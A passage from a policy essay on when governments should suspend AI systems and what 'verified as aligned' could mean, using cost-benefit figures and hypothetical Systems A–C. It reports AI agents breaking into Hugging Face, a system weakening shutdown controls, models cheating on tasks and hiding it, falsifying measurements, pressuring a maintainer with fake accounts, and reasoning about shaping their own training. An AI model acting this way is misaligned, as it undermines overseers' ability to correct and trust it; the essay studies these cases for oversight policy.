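OpenAI also produced some evidence against suspension. After the incident, it measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI also found that its existing monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, if anyone had applied it to those tests. OpenAI has an interest in finding that its product was safe, and a hundredth of the old rate may still be too high for a model that runs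 millions of times a day. But officials who wanted to suspend a commercial model after such an incident would have to explain why those safeguards weren't enough.

### Is it worth the cost?

Suppose, for illustration, that suspending System B would cost its customers $20 million a day, because the best substitute is worth that much less to them, and that the feared harm would cost $100 billion. Each day of operation then carries an expected loss of $100 billion multiplied by the probability of the harm that day. This loss equals the daily cost of suspension when the probability is $20 million divided by $100 billion, or 1 in 5,000. If the daily risk is higher, the suspension is worth its cost.

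A daily risk of one in 5,000 adds up to about a 7% chance of disaster over a year. An official who suspends System B on these numbers has to believe the danger is at least that great, which is a much stronger belief than thinking disaster is possible.

Only the risk that the suspension would remove should count. If half of the danger comes from the developer's internal use and the order doesn't touch that, the probability has to be twice as high to justify the same cost. The break-even point also moves with the other assumptions, all of them invented:

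| Illustrative assumptions | Break-even daily probability |
|---|---|
| Loss of $20 million a day, feared harm of $100 billion | 1 in 5,000 |
| The same, but suspension removes only half of the risk | 1 in 2,500 |
| The same, but suspension removes only a tenth of the risk | 1 in 500 |
| Customers have a good backup, so they lose only $5 million a day | 1 in 20,000 |
| Loss of $20 million a day, feared harm of $10 trillion | 1 in 500,000 |

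The same calculation should include milder measures. Suppose that, without new safeguards, System B had a 1 in 100 chance each day of causing the disaster. That is fifty times the risk needed to justify a suspension. If new safeguards cut the daily risk a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000, it would be too low to justify a suspension, and System B should stay on.

The loss to customers depends heavily on whether they have prepared. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could itself cause deaths. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, describes businesses that had to start planning for continuity after the models became unavailable. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* suggests that companies keep a second system ready to take over. A government that wants to be able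 to suspend AI systems could require hospitals and power companies to do the same. Maintaining these backups would cost money every year, but it would make a later suspension much easier to justify.

### When nobody knows the probability

Nobody could measure the daily probability that System B will cause a disaster. Suppose one group of experts puts it at 1 in 500 and another at 1 in 500,000. On the first estimate, the expected loss from leaving System B on is $200 million a day, ten times the cost of suspending it. On the second, it is $200,000, a hundredth of the cost. An official who thinks there is a 10% chance that the pessimists are right should suspend it, because the weighted average of the two losses is about $20.2 million a day, slightly more than the $20 million cost of suspension. Being unsure of the probability can therefore strengthen the case for suspension, as long as the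 official has a reason to take the pessimists seriously.

The case for suspension is stronger still when the harm would be irreversible, because officials can switch System B back on next month but can't undo deaths or the release of a pathogen. Waiting is worthwhile when better evidence is likely to arrive soon, because officials can still decide later whether to restore the system. But a suspension can also do permanent harm, for example if a patient dies because a hospital lost its diagnostic system.

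An official could use this reasoning to justify suspending any system by imagining a large enough catastrophe. If the feared harm is $10 trillion, a daily probability of 1 in 500,000 is enough to justify suspension, and nobody could rule that out for any capable model. The best protection is to insist on evidence about the particular system before calculating the expected harm.

Many people would rather rely on the precautionary principle, which says roughly that a lack of proof is no excuse for ignoring a serious danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses it to argue that governments have a duty under international law to regulate AI, based partly on the right to life. Scientists disagree about whether AI threatens human survival, but the article argues that waiting for them to agree could be fatal. This is a decent argument for having rules and inspectors, but it is much less helpful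 to an official deciding whether to switch off one product that people are using.

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) quotes a weaker and a stronger version of the precautionary principle. The weaker, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The stronger, from the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, and says the person behind the activity should have to prove that it is safe.

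Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both. If System A is switched off, engineers have to run the grid by hand and may cause a blackout themselves. The principle would forbid both handing the grid to the engineers and leaving System A in charge.

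Sunstein says people think the principle gives an answer because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. A minister who has spent the week reading about Hugging Face is likely to overestimate the risk from System B and forget the companies whose software it maintains.

The critique is convincing against the Wingspread version. It is much weaker against the Rio version, which already takes cost into account and only stops officials from treating uncertainty as an excuse. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis versus the Precautionary Principle*, Mandel and Gathii (2006) reply that Sunstein's own proposals don't solve the problems of cost-benefit analysis, and they recommend reformulating the principle to withstand the critique.

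Sunstein later considered cases where people can imagine the bad outcomes but can't assign them probabilities, possibly including some that involve AI. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, he notes that people in such cases are tempted to follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. For System B, that would mean comparing a $100 billion disaster with a suspension cost that grows by $20 million a day. The rule would keep System B off for 5,000 days, or nearly fourteen years, even if the disaster was extremely unlikely. Officials who know nothing about the probability might accept that, but they nearly always know something, if only how often the system has misbehaved and what it had access to at the time.

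### A doubt with no date

A government that suspends a system "until its alignment is verified" has to believe that verification is possible. One objection is that if nobody knows how long verification will take, perhaps nobody knows whether it will ever succeed, and the suspension is in effect a ban.

There is a good reply for System A. Investigators have logs and know what failure occurred and on which night, so they have something definite to look for, even if they can't promise to find it by June. Aviation investigators often start in a similar position. System B is more difficult because a clean result might mean only that it had learned to hide the behaviour, and current tests probably couldn't distinguish the two cases.

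A government could reasonably keep System B off even if verification were impossible, provided the daily risk stayed above the break-even point, because being unable to test for a danger doesn't reduce it. But officials should then call the order a ban, so that the developer can stop paying engineers to seek verification and customers can switch permanently to something else. To call it a suspension, officials should be able to name the question they want answered and an investigation that has a fair chance of answering it.

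The missing date may matter less than it seems, because AI models are soon surpassed. Within a year, System B's customers will probably be able to buy something better, so the daily loss from keeping it off may fall to almost nothing. Its developer may also prefer to train a successor without the fault. The unanswered question would then apply to the successor, which the developer may well have built by similar methods.

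### Amodei's case for the power

Two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the US government should be able to stop dangerous AI models. Anthropic had previously asked mainly for transparency. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a strict law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, convinced him that the risks had arrived.

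He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft. Leading AI models, like aircraft, would have to pass technical tests, and the government could have a model's release "blocked or reversed" if the model failed. The power would cover four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. System C could fall under hacking and System B under loss of control. System A would qualify only if investigators had some reason to think that people had lost control of it.

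The comparison with aircraft works better for System C than for System B. Inspectors can check an aircraft for a cracked part, but they have no comparable way to check an AI system for unwanted goals. Amodei admits that regulators often lack the information they need, and he says Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy shows that a fixed list of requirements is very likely to go wrong. Requirements that hardly matter can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks are left out. A government should consider this before making System B's return depend on passing thirty hastily written tests.

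The *Advanced AI Framework*, a fuller proposal that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, is more cautious about restricting systems already in use. An agency could restrict them only "in extreme cases" and after certain violations, for example if the developer skipped a required evaluation or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. One option would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Another would require it to go to court, with an emergency order that lapsed after a set period unless a judge upheld it. Under these rules, the reviewers who caught System B weakening off switches would have to persuade a qualified evaluator before the agency could act. That might take weeks, and the delay could be dangerous if the reviewers are right.

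Amodei's critics suspect self-interest. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, warns that companies can use safety rules to shut out competitors, and says Amodei wants to restrict open models. Anthropic's proposal exempts any developer that earns no more than $500 million a year from AI and spends no more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so it wouldn't shut out start-ups. It could still hurt a large company that publishes its models' weights, because published weights can't be recalled. Anthropic would benefit from that, but the problem exists regardless of Anthropic's motives.

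### The risk of political abuse

A power to suspend AI systems over their alignment is unusually easy to abuse. Whether a system is aligned depends on whose intentions count, and no developer can prove that its model has no hidden goals. A minister who disliked a chatbot's answers about an election could call them a sign of misalignment and demand that the company prove otherwise, and the company might quietly change the answers in response.

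Amodei saw this danger and asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein compared that request with the order Anthropic received two days later and concluded that it was presumably not what Amodei had in mind.

Lutnick suspended two models without a statute meant for the purpose. People who think no government should have this power would therefore not remove it by refusing to pass a better law. Officials would still have the powers they can improvise, which tend to have fewer limits. Amodei argues that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with sole control of very powerful AI. If he is right, each needs some way of checking the other.

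Under Anthropic's framework, an agency would have to hold all models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards, which seems an especially useful safeguard here. If officials suspended System B for weakening off switches, they would have to look for the same behaviour in its competitors and publish what they found. This would make it harder for a minister to act on a grudge against one company, and honest officials need to test the substitutes anyway.

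### Who should have to prove it?

If the evidence about System B is inconclusive, the burden of proof decides which side loses. The Wingspread approach would put that burden on the developer, which has some merit because the developer profits from the system and holds nearly all of the evidence. Even Wijk and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI's offices with its help, depended on the company for their transcripts. OpenAI limited them to studying the agents' behaviour in the attack, excluding its safeguards and planned repairs, and it could redact anything that wasn't public. They reported that, beyond the redactions they noted, it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but a government facing a hostile company might not get evidence that complete.

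On the other hand, the developer of System B can't prove that the system isn't misaligned. It can repair the fault that reviewers found and show that the behaviour hasn't recurred in any trial so far, but a sceptic can still say that System B has learned to hide it. If the developer has to remove all doubt, System B will never return to service, and neither would any competing system once suspended.

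The developer should have to produce the evidence, including logs, test results and access to the model. If it refuses, officials should be free to assume the worst. The government should have to persuade a neutral decision-maker that the danger is real. In the first days, a reasonable suspicion of grave harm should be enough, because nobody has had time to investigate and a short suspension does relatively little damage.

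A government should treat System A more strictly because it caused a blackout that killed forty people, and engineers can run the grid without it. Its developer should have to explain the blackout before System A controls anyone's electricity again, however long that takes. If the developer never explains it, the suspension would mostly harm the developer, and would do less harm than a second blackout.

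The government's burden of proof for keeping System B suspended should grow with time, because officials have had longer to investigate. If capable testers with full access have spent three months searching for the behaviour and found nothing, System B is probably less dangerous than it seemed on the first day. How much less depends on how likely they were to find the behaviour if it existed. A heavier burden also makes it harder for a government to keep a product off the market on a suspicion it has stopped investigating. Accumulated losses are not a reason to raise the burden. If a suspension has already cost $2 billion, that money is gone whether or not System B returns, and the decision still depends on future risks and costs.

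The time limit on a suspension should pause during delays the developer causes. Otherwise, a developer could use up the time by answering every request for logs three weeks late. The limit should keep running during delays the government causes, so that an agency can't extend a suspension by understaffing its testing team.

If the developer of System B has cooperated fully for six months and the testers have found no further trace of the fault, an official who still wants to keep the system suspended should need a better reason than "we can't be sure it is aligned". That uncertainty existed when System B went on sale, and it applies equally to the product its customers are using instead.

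## What "verified as aligned" could mean in an order

Suppose officials suspend System B, the coding assistant that weakened its customers' shutdown controls, "until it is verified as aligned". A tester who receives that order doesn't know what to look for, how hard to look or what result counts as a pass. Officials could be more specific in at least six ways, arranged here roughly from strictest to loosest:

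| Release condition | System B may return when… |
|---|---|
| Proof | someone has proved mathematically that it never writes code that weakens a shutdown control |
| Safety case | an independent reviewer accepts a written argument that it is safe enough for writing commercial software |
| Audit | investigators have searched it for hidden goals and found none |
| Correction | it no longer weakens shutdown controls in specified trials |
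| Comparison | it is no more dangerous than the coding assistants still on sale |
| Net benefit | its benefits outweigh its remaining risk |

None of these uses the word "aligned". That makes them easier to apply, but a system could meet most of them without being aligned.

### Proof of a stated property

Some researchers hope to certify AI systems by mathematical proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) described three requirements: a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification. They thought tests alone could not provide such a guarantee.

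For System B, someone would first have to define "weakens" and "shutdown control" precisely enough for a computer, and the definitions would have to fit the software of thousands of companies. The proof would then have to cover every request a customer could make.

No leading model could meet this condition today. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a tool for verifying language models, acknowledges that researchers generally consider rigorous verification infeasible for models this large. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gets rigorous results on a much narrower problem, calculating a minimum probability that a model will answer a single prompt harmfully. For a small Meta model asked for the ingredients of a bomb, it proves that this probability is at least about 6 in 10 million under one setting. That proves only that a harmful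 answer is possible, whereas officials would want proof that it is impossible or extremely unlikely.

The experiment also shows how a proof can mislead. It counted an answer as harmful if the answer named any of three acids, so a model that gave other dangerous instructions without naming one would have counted as harmless. A proof about System B could likewise be correct but fail to cover some way of disabling an off switch, because nobody had thought to include it in the definition.

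Verification also has limits in principle. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any fixed system of proof rules will fail to certify some sufficiently complex cases, however much computing power is available. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states its main theorem in its title. These results rule out a method that works for every system, which is less discouraging for an official who needs a verdict on only one. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes a similar concession about other theorems of this kind but argues that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use.

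Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded a programme, Safeguarded AI, to try to put the proof agenda into practice. In 2024 the programme aimed to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that check for mathematical guarantees. In the May 2026 revision of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools for mathematical verification, with cybersecurity as the first application. Proof may help with a suspension there too, because engineers can prove things about the ordinary software between a large model and the machines it controls, even if they never prove much about the model itself.

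### A safety case that a reviewer accepts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If an official requires one before lifting a suspension, meeting that requirement shows that a reviewer found the argument convincing, but it doesn't fully establish that the system is safe.

AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, started by planning sketches of safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, with a focus on loss of control. Developers have since written documents that come close to full safety cases. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models take on their own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review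 of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and agreed with the assessment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted a similar conclusion about a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, but found some of the supporting claims weak.

Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. Rejecting an argument does not show that its conclusion is false, but under a suspension order the system would stay off anyway, just as it would if the reviewer had found it dangerous.

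So a leading model can probably meet this condition if officials will tolerate a small risk, but they would have to decide how small before the review starts. Anthropic called its 2025 document a risk report to emphasise that it wasn't arguing that it had achieved "a specific pre-determined level of risk". A release condition must specify such a level, or the reviewer will have to choose one.

A suspension also stops a system from building up a record of public use, which can be useful evidence. METR accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6 partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. The developer of a suspended system may have to ask for a limited return, perhaps to a few customers who agree to close monitoring, before it can complete the argument for a full return.

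Safety cases are most likely to mislead by omission, because the developer chooses what to include. In these reviews, METR judged Anthropic's argument rather than building its own. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises how AI developers have adopted safety cases and recommends methods from established safety engineering, where the argument covers a system from development until after its release. A reviewer should therefore review System B's safety case again once customers are using the system.

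### An audit that finds no hidden goals

An audit can show that specific people, using specific access and methods, searched a system and found no hidden goal. Officials who shorten this to "System B has no hidden goals" are claiming more than the audit showed.

The auditors would need System B's weights, its training records and the logs of its work for customers. Officials would also want to know how often the same auditors had found goals that other researchers planted in a model. A search that finds nothing is decent evidence that System B has no hidden goals if the auditors usually find the planted ones, but it is worthless if they never do.

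Tests for sabotage have found no confirmed case in several leading models, so those models could plausibly pass an audit too. But a model with a hidden goal might also pass if it can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. An order that requires only that auditors "find none" also gives the developer an incentive to hire the least capable auditors officials will accept. Officials should specify the audit's methods, the auditors' access and a minimum amount of work, and should require the auditors to state which kinds of hidden goal they would probably have missed.

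### Correction of the reported fault

Anthropic met a condition like this in June, although nobody had published one. Its new classifier blocked Amazon's technique, and a known fault almost stopped occurring in repeated trials. A current model can clearly achieve that, and a developer knows what work to do. The FRONTIER Act would encourage such conditions, because an order would have to describe any corrective action that could remove the imminent risk.

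The reviewers have several hundred programs in which System B weakened a control. They could give the developer half of the requests that produced those programs and keep the other half for the test. If the developer had them all, it could train System B to behave well on only those requests. The reviewers should also try new requests, since a fault may reappear when a customer uses a different programming language.

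A correction that seems successful might only teach System B to hide the behaviour better. Großmann cites research on monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Training a model against such a monitor can encourage it to conceal the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. This is a much smaller worry for System C because its fault is in a filter, which has no motive to deceive.

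Requiring System C to have no bypasses would be a poor standard, because someone will always find another. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could discover it. The proposal is a draft, and Anthropic has an interest in a standard that allows small gaps. But officials could use something like it to keep System C suspended only while a known bypass scores high.

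### Comparison with other models

Officials could let System B return once it is no more dangerous than the coding assistants still on sale. Testers would run the same trials on all of them, with the same tools and permissions. Many leading models could probably meet this condition, since they resemble each other in design and training. The condition is also fair to the developer, because officials can't demand more from it than from its competitors.

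However, if all the assistants weaken shutdown controls, System B passes even though everyone is still in danger. Officials can also make the condition almost meaningless by comparing System B with the worst assistant on sale. And equal behaviour doesn't mean equal risk. If System B has a million customers and its rival has a thousand, the same fault rate will produce about a thousand times as many weakened controls.

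### Benefits that outweigh the remaining risk

The loosest condition would allow System B to return once its benefits outweigh the risks from its faults. The FRONTIER Act uses a similar balance to define acceptable risk mitigation. Using the invented figures from earlier, System B could return when the daily probability of disaster fell below 1 in 5,000.

Many leading models would meet this condition on their developers' estimates, which outsiders would struggle to disprove. A very profitable system could pass while pursuing goals that nobody gave it, and a harmless system could fail because few people found it useful.

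A tester can count how often System B weakens a control, but whether a software company's savings justify a risk to strangers is a political judgement that testing can't settle. That may well be the right question for a government to ask, as long as officials take responsibility for the answer instead of calling it a technical finding.

### Aligned with whom?

System B is an easy case in one respect, because its developer, its customers and the public would all want shutdown controls to work. They often disagree about other things. Großmann, drawing on work by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, distinguishes alignment with people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. An order that uses the word "aligned" has to specify which of these the system must be aligned with, and whose.

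It is fairly easy to test whether a system follows its developer's intentions if the developer wrote them down beforehand. But by that standard, a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking all night is aligned if its developer wanted it to do that. The user's intentions are no better as a general standard, since System C would meet it by doing exactly what a hacker wants.

The law's advantage is that everyone can read it and a court can settle what it means. But it barely covers most of what a chatbot does, and a system that operates in fifty countries may face contradictory laws. That leaves the public's values. Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally decide which risks are acceptable, and Ammann's programme aims to find ways for the people affected to help write specifications. Großmann objects that a fair process just moves the disagreement to what counts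 as fair. That is true, but people can often accept a procedure, such as an election, when they would never agree on the result in advance.

An official in a hurry won't hold a vote to decide what the public's values are. Suppose a minister suspends a popular chatbot until it is "aligned with public values". The tester needs questions and acceptable answers, so the ministry supplies 200 questions with answers. Forty of them are about immigration, the central bank and the conduct of the last election. The chatbot may return when it gives acceptable answers to 190. Even if it answers the other 160 questions acceptably, it has to give the minister's preferred answer to at least 30 of the political ones.

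The developer can retrain the chatbot in a few days or lose its income. The minister has not openly prohibited any opinion, and the public may never see the list. Other companies will probably hear about it and adjust their own chatbots before anyone asks them to. Großmann notes that other researchers have argued more generally that alignment methods can enable censorship and manipulation.

The best protection is to limit these orders to what a system does with its access and what it reports about its own actions. Testers can compare those reports with logs, without judging political questions such as who deserved to win an election. Nearly everyone would object to an AI system that exceeds its permissions, switches off a monitor or lies about having done so. This limit would leave out some harms, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, but lawmakers can write rules that name those harms directly.

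Officials should also judge a system by limits that existed when it acted, because a minister who is allowed to define the intended behaviour after an accident can find misalignment in any accident. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Its work might have suited everyone's intentions at the time. If transformers later caused great harm, someone could then call the system misaligned, although nothing about it had changed.

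### What the finding covers

OpenAI found after the Hugging Face break-in that a model can be much less likely to attack other systems when it runs with a finished product's instructions and software. A finding about the bare model could therefore greatly overstate the product's risk. A finding about the product would not cover another company that rents the same model and connects it to a payment system. The tester should examine System B with the tools and permissions it will have when it returns to service, and the finding should cover only that setup.

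Testing one copy of a model is not enough to clear a thousand copies that exchange messages, because an agent in a group can use its peers' behavior as an excuse that it would not have alone. Großmann quotes the reasoning of one agent that joined the Hugging Face attack: "task impossible, peers doing it".

Developers also change their models often. METR's review of the argument about automated research covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so a more capable successor would need a new review. To avoid some of that work, Anthropic's 2025 pilot extended its conclusion to future models within a stated scope. An order could do the same for System B, allowing minor updates under the original finding but not retraining or a large gain in capability. METR (2025) also plans to assess the risk from each company as a whole, which could suit a developer whose internal models change every few weeks.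 But a company-wide assessment would be a strange basis for releasing one product, since a careful company can still make a bad model.

A finding can become outdated even if it was accurate when made. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company's second risk report raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons for the worse, after disclosing a classifier gap that it had failed to notice for eleven months, so anyone who relied on the earlier rating during those months had an incorrect estimate of the risk.

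The world can change while the model stays the same. In another of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work seems harmless until a pathogen emerges that depends on a similar interaction, and the same skill becomes dangerous.

An order might have a finding expire after six months, or sooner if the developer retrains the model, gives it substantial new permissions or learns of a similar fault. The developer should then have to get a new review while the system keeps running. If the system had to shut down at expiry, a government could suspend it again by failing to book a tester, without showing that it was dangerous.

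### Which condition fits which system?

System A, which cut power to a city, needs a safety case for running that city's grid. The case should explain the blackout. If a faulty sensor caused it, engineers can replace the sensor and replay the readings from that night. They could also install ordinary software that rejects any command to cut power to more than one district, and prove that this software works.

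Ammann doubts that anyone can find a conventional proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. Engineers could instead train an AI system to search for a mathematical certificate, which would be much easier to check than to find. But the certificate would establish stability only under the engineers' model of the grid. It wouldn't show whether System A had a goal of its own, although a narrow guarantee against blackouts would still be worth having.

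For System B, officials should require a correction that works on requests its developer hasn't seen. They should then require an audit with stated methods, because the correction may have taught System B to hide the fault. If rival assistants fail the same trials, the problem is industry-wide, and keeping one product off the market won't solve it. System B could then return to customers whose own engineers review every change it makes to shutdown code, and to everyone else a few months later.

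System C needs only a better filter, and an audit of its goals would delay its return without making anyone safer.

### Conditions that nobody can meet

For System B, the strictest condition would produce less evidence about the fault than a looser one, though a nervous official might want to apply it to all three systems. Suppose the order requires proof that System B has no hidden goals. Nobody knows how to define a hidden goal mathematically, let alone prove that a large model lacks one. The developer would have no way to get System B back, so it would sensibly stop paying for the repairs and audits that could provide evidence about the fault.

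The same problem arises with proposals to stop AI development in general. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Großmann thinks nobody can solve it once and for all, because people's values, the systems and the society around them keep changing. If that is right, the proposal amounts to a permanent ban. Its supporters might accept one, since they fear human extinction, but they would then have to argue for that instead of a pause.

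Before signing a suspension order, officials can check whether a model they are willing to leave on sale would meet the order's condition for lifting the suspension. If that model would also fail, they should loosen the condition or explain why they are suspending only System B.

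## What current alignment tests can show

Current methods are fairly good at finding misalignment but much worse at showing that there is none, which is what an order to keep a system off "until its alignment is verified" requires. Suppose System B's developer has retrained it, and a tester has to report whether it still weakens shutdown controls. If it weakens one, the tester can show officials the code, but if it weakens none, the result covers only those trials, and the tester has to argue about everything else System B might do.

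### Watching what a model does

In a behavioural test, testers give a model a task and some tools, and record what it does. They often include a chance to misbehave, such as a shortcut that breaks the rules. They repeat the test because the same model can act differently each time.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan released results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model faced 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

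Results like these are better for comparing models, since every model faces the same scenarios, than for predicting what a model will do in real use, where the incentives to cheat differ. Even if the lowest cheating rate carried over, a model that handled a million such tasks a day would cheat 8,000 times a day.

The rate also depends on how hard testers look. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts at hacking exercises, one for each combination of 22 models, 23 tasks and three prompts. Under the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from a hacking benchmark. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only passes and the second covers all logs. But NIST warned that its figures showed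 what its tool had detected and were not an absolute claim about any model. Kouremetis also tried forbidding the models to cheat and threatening them with failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the instructions made four models cheat more.

As the Hugging Face attack suggested, agents can behave much worse in teams than alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's attempt. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

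### What a good score missed

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, one of the two models in the June order, it reported that an automated alignment assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

In July, Britain's AISI identified an incident in its tests of Mythos 5's hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into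 accepting it. AISI said that no real-world harm resulted.

The US government lifted its June order because safeguards against misuse had improved. Within weeks, a test of hacking skill found a serious alignment failure. The failure occurred without the public product's safeguards, so it doesn't show that the order should have continued. But Anthropic's good score had given officials no indication of the problem.

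AISI's researchers then rebuilt the exercise as a safe simulation so that they could vary it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model frequently concluded that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. These attacks are strong evidence of a fault because the model's answers rule out the simplest excuse, that it had no way of knowing anyone could get hurt. The researchers found similar, less prominent results in models from other companies.

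Testers also found troubling behaviour in earlier models. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, though less often than its predecessor o3. The goals in the model's instructions strongly influenced how deceptive it was. Testers therefore have to try System B with the kinds of instructions its customers write, including careless ones.

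### Searching for a goal that someone planted

A clean audit of System B is only as reliable as the auditors' record of finding goals planted in other models. To establish that record, researchers train a model to pursue a secret goal and ask auditors to identify that goal. The auditors get a fixed amount of time and access, which may include the weights and training records.

Suppose auditors examine 20 models with planted hidden goals and find the goal in 15. They also examine 20 ordinary models and report no hidden goals. They then audit System B, which officials think has a 5% chance of having a hidden goal, and find nothing. If the auditors really detect three-quarters of hidden goals and never raise a false alarm, the chance falls to about 1.3%. If they had found only 5 of the 20 planted goals, a clean audit would lower it only to about 3.8%.

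These figures are invented, but real ones would also need some caution. A team that finds the planted goal in 15 of 20 models might have a true success rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%. A more serious problem is that the researchers choose the planted goal and how to teach it. Nobody knows whether a goal that develops by itself during months of training would be harder or easier to find, so officials have to judge how well skill at finding planted goals predicts skill at finding goals that develop this way.

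### Looking inside the model

As a model runs, it computes a huge number of internal values. Interpretability researchers try to identify patterns in these values that correspond to concepts such as deception. They can then look for moments when a pattern is active, even if the model writes nothing suspicious.

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Section 4b*, part of a reader's notes on the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests), describes how Anthropic ran an automated search of training transcripts for patterns linked to deception, reward hacking and awareness of being tested.

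Test results can show that a fault is worse than it looked. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic found internal signs that the model was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them, which makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely.

A clean result is harder to interpret, because the pattern that researchers label "deception" might be missing from some kinds of deception they never studied. The pattern might also be active when a model is only reading a novel about a liar. These methods help investigators decide where to look, but no one can yet determine a model's goals from its weights.

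### Reading its written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. It can be very revealing, as it was after the attack on Hugging Face.

In October 2026, Højmark and Newman, two researchers at the safety lab Apollo Research, reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might change it, or later models, if its developer used those actions for training. For example, it reasoned that a misaligned action could be reinforced and so become more likely in future. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), they call this update-aware reasoning. They noticed it in transcripts from routine tests that did not mention training, and they had not tried to provoke it.

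GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developer wanted, so its reasoning was in a sense well meant. But a model could use the same kind of reasoning to protect goals that nobody wanted. Its good behaviour during training would then be poor evidence of how it would behave once deployed. This is one way System B could keep its fault through retraining. Højmark and Newman conclude that evaluators should study models throughout training, not just when they are finished.

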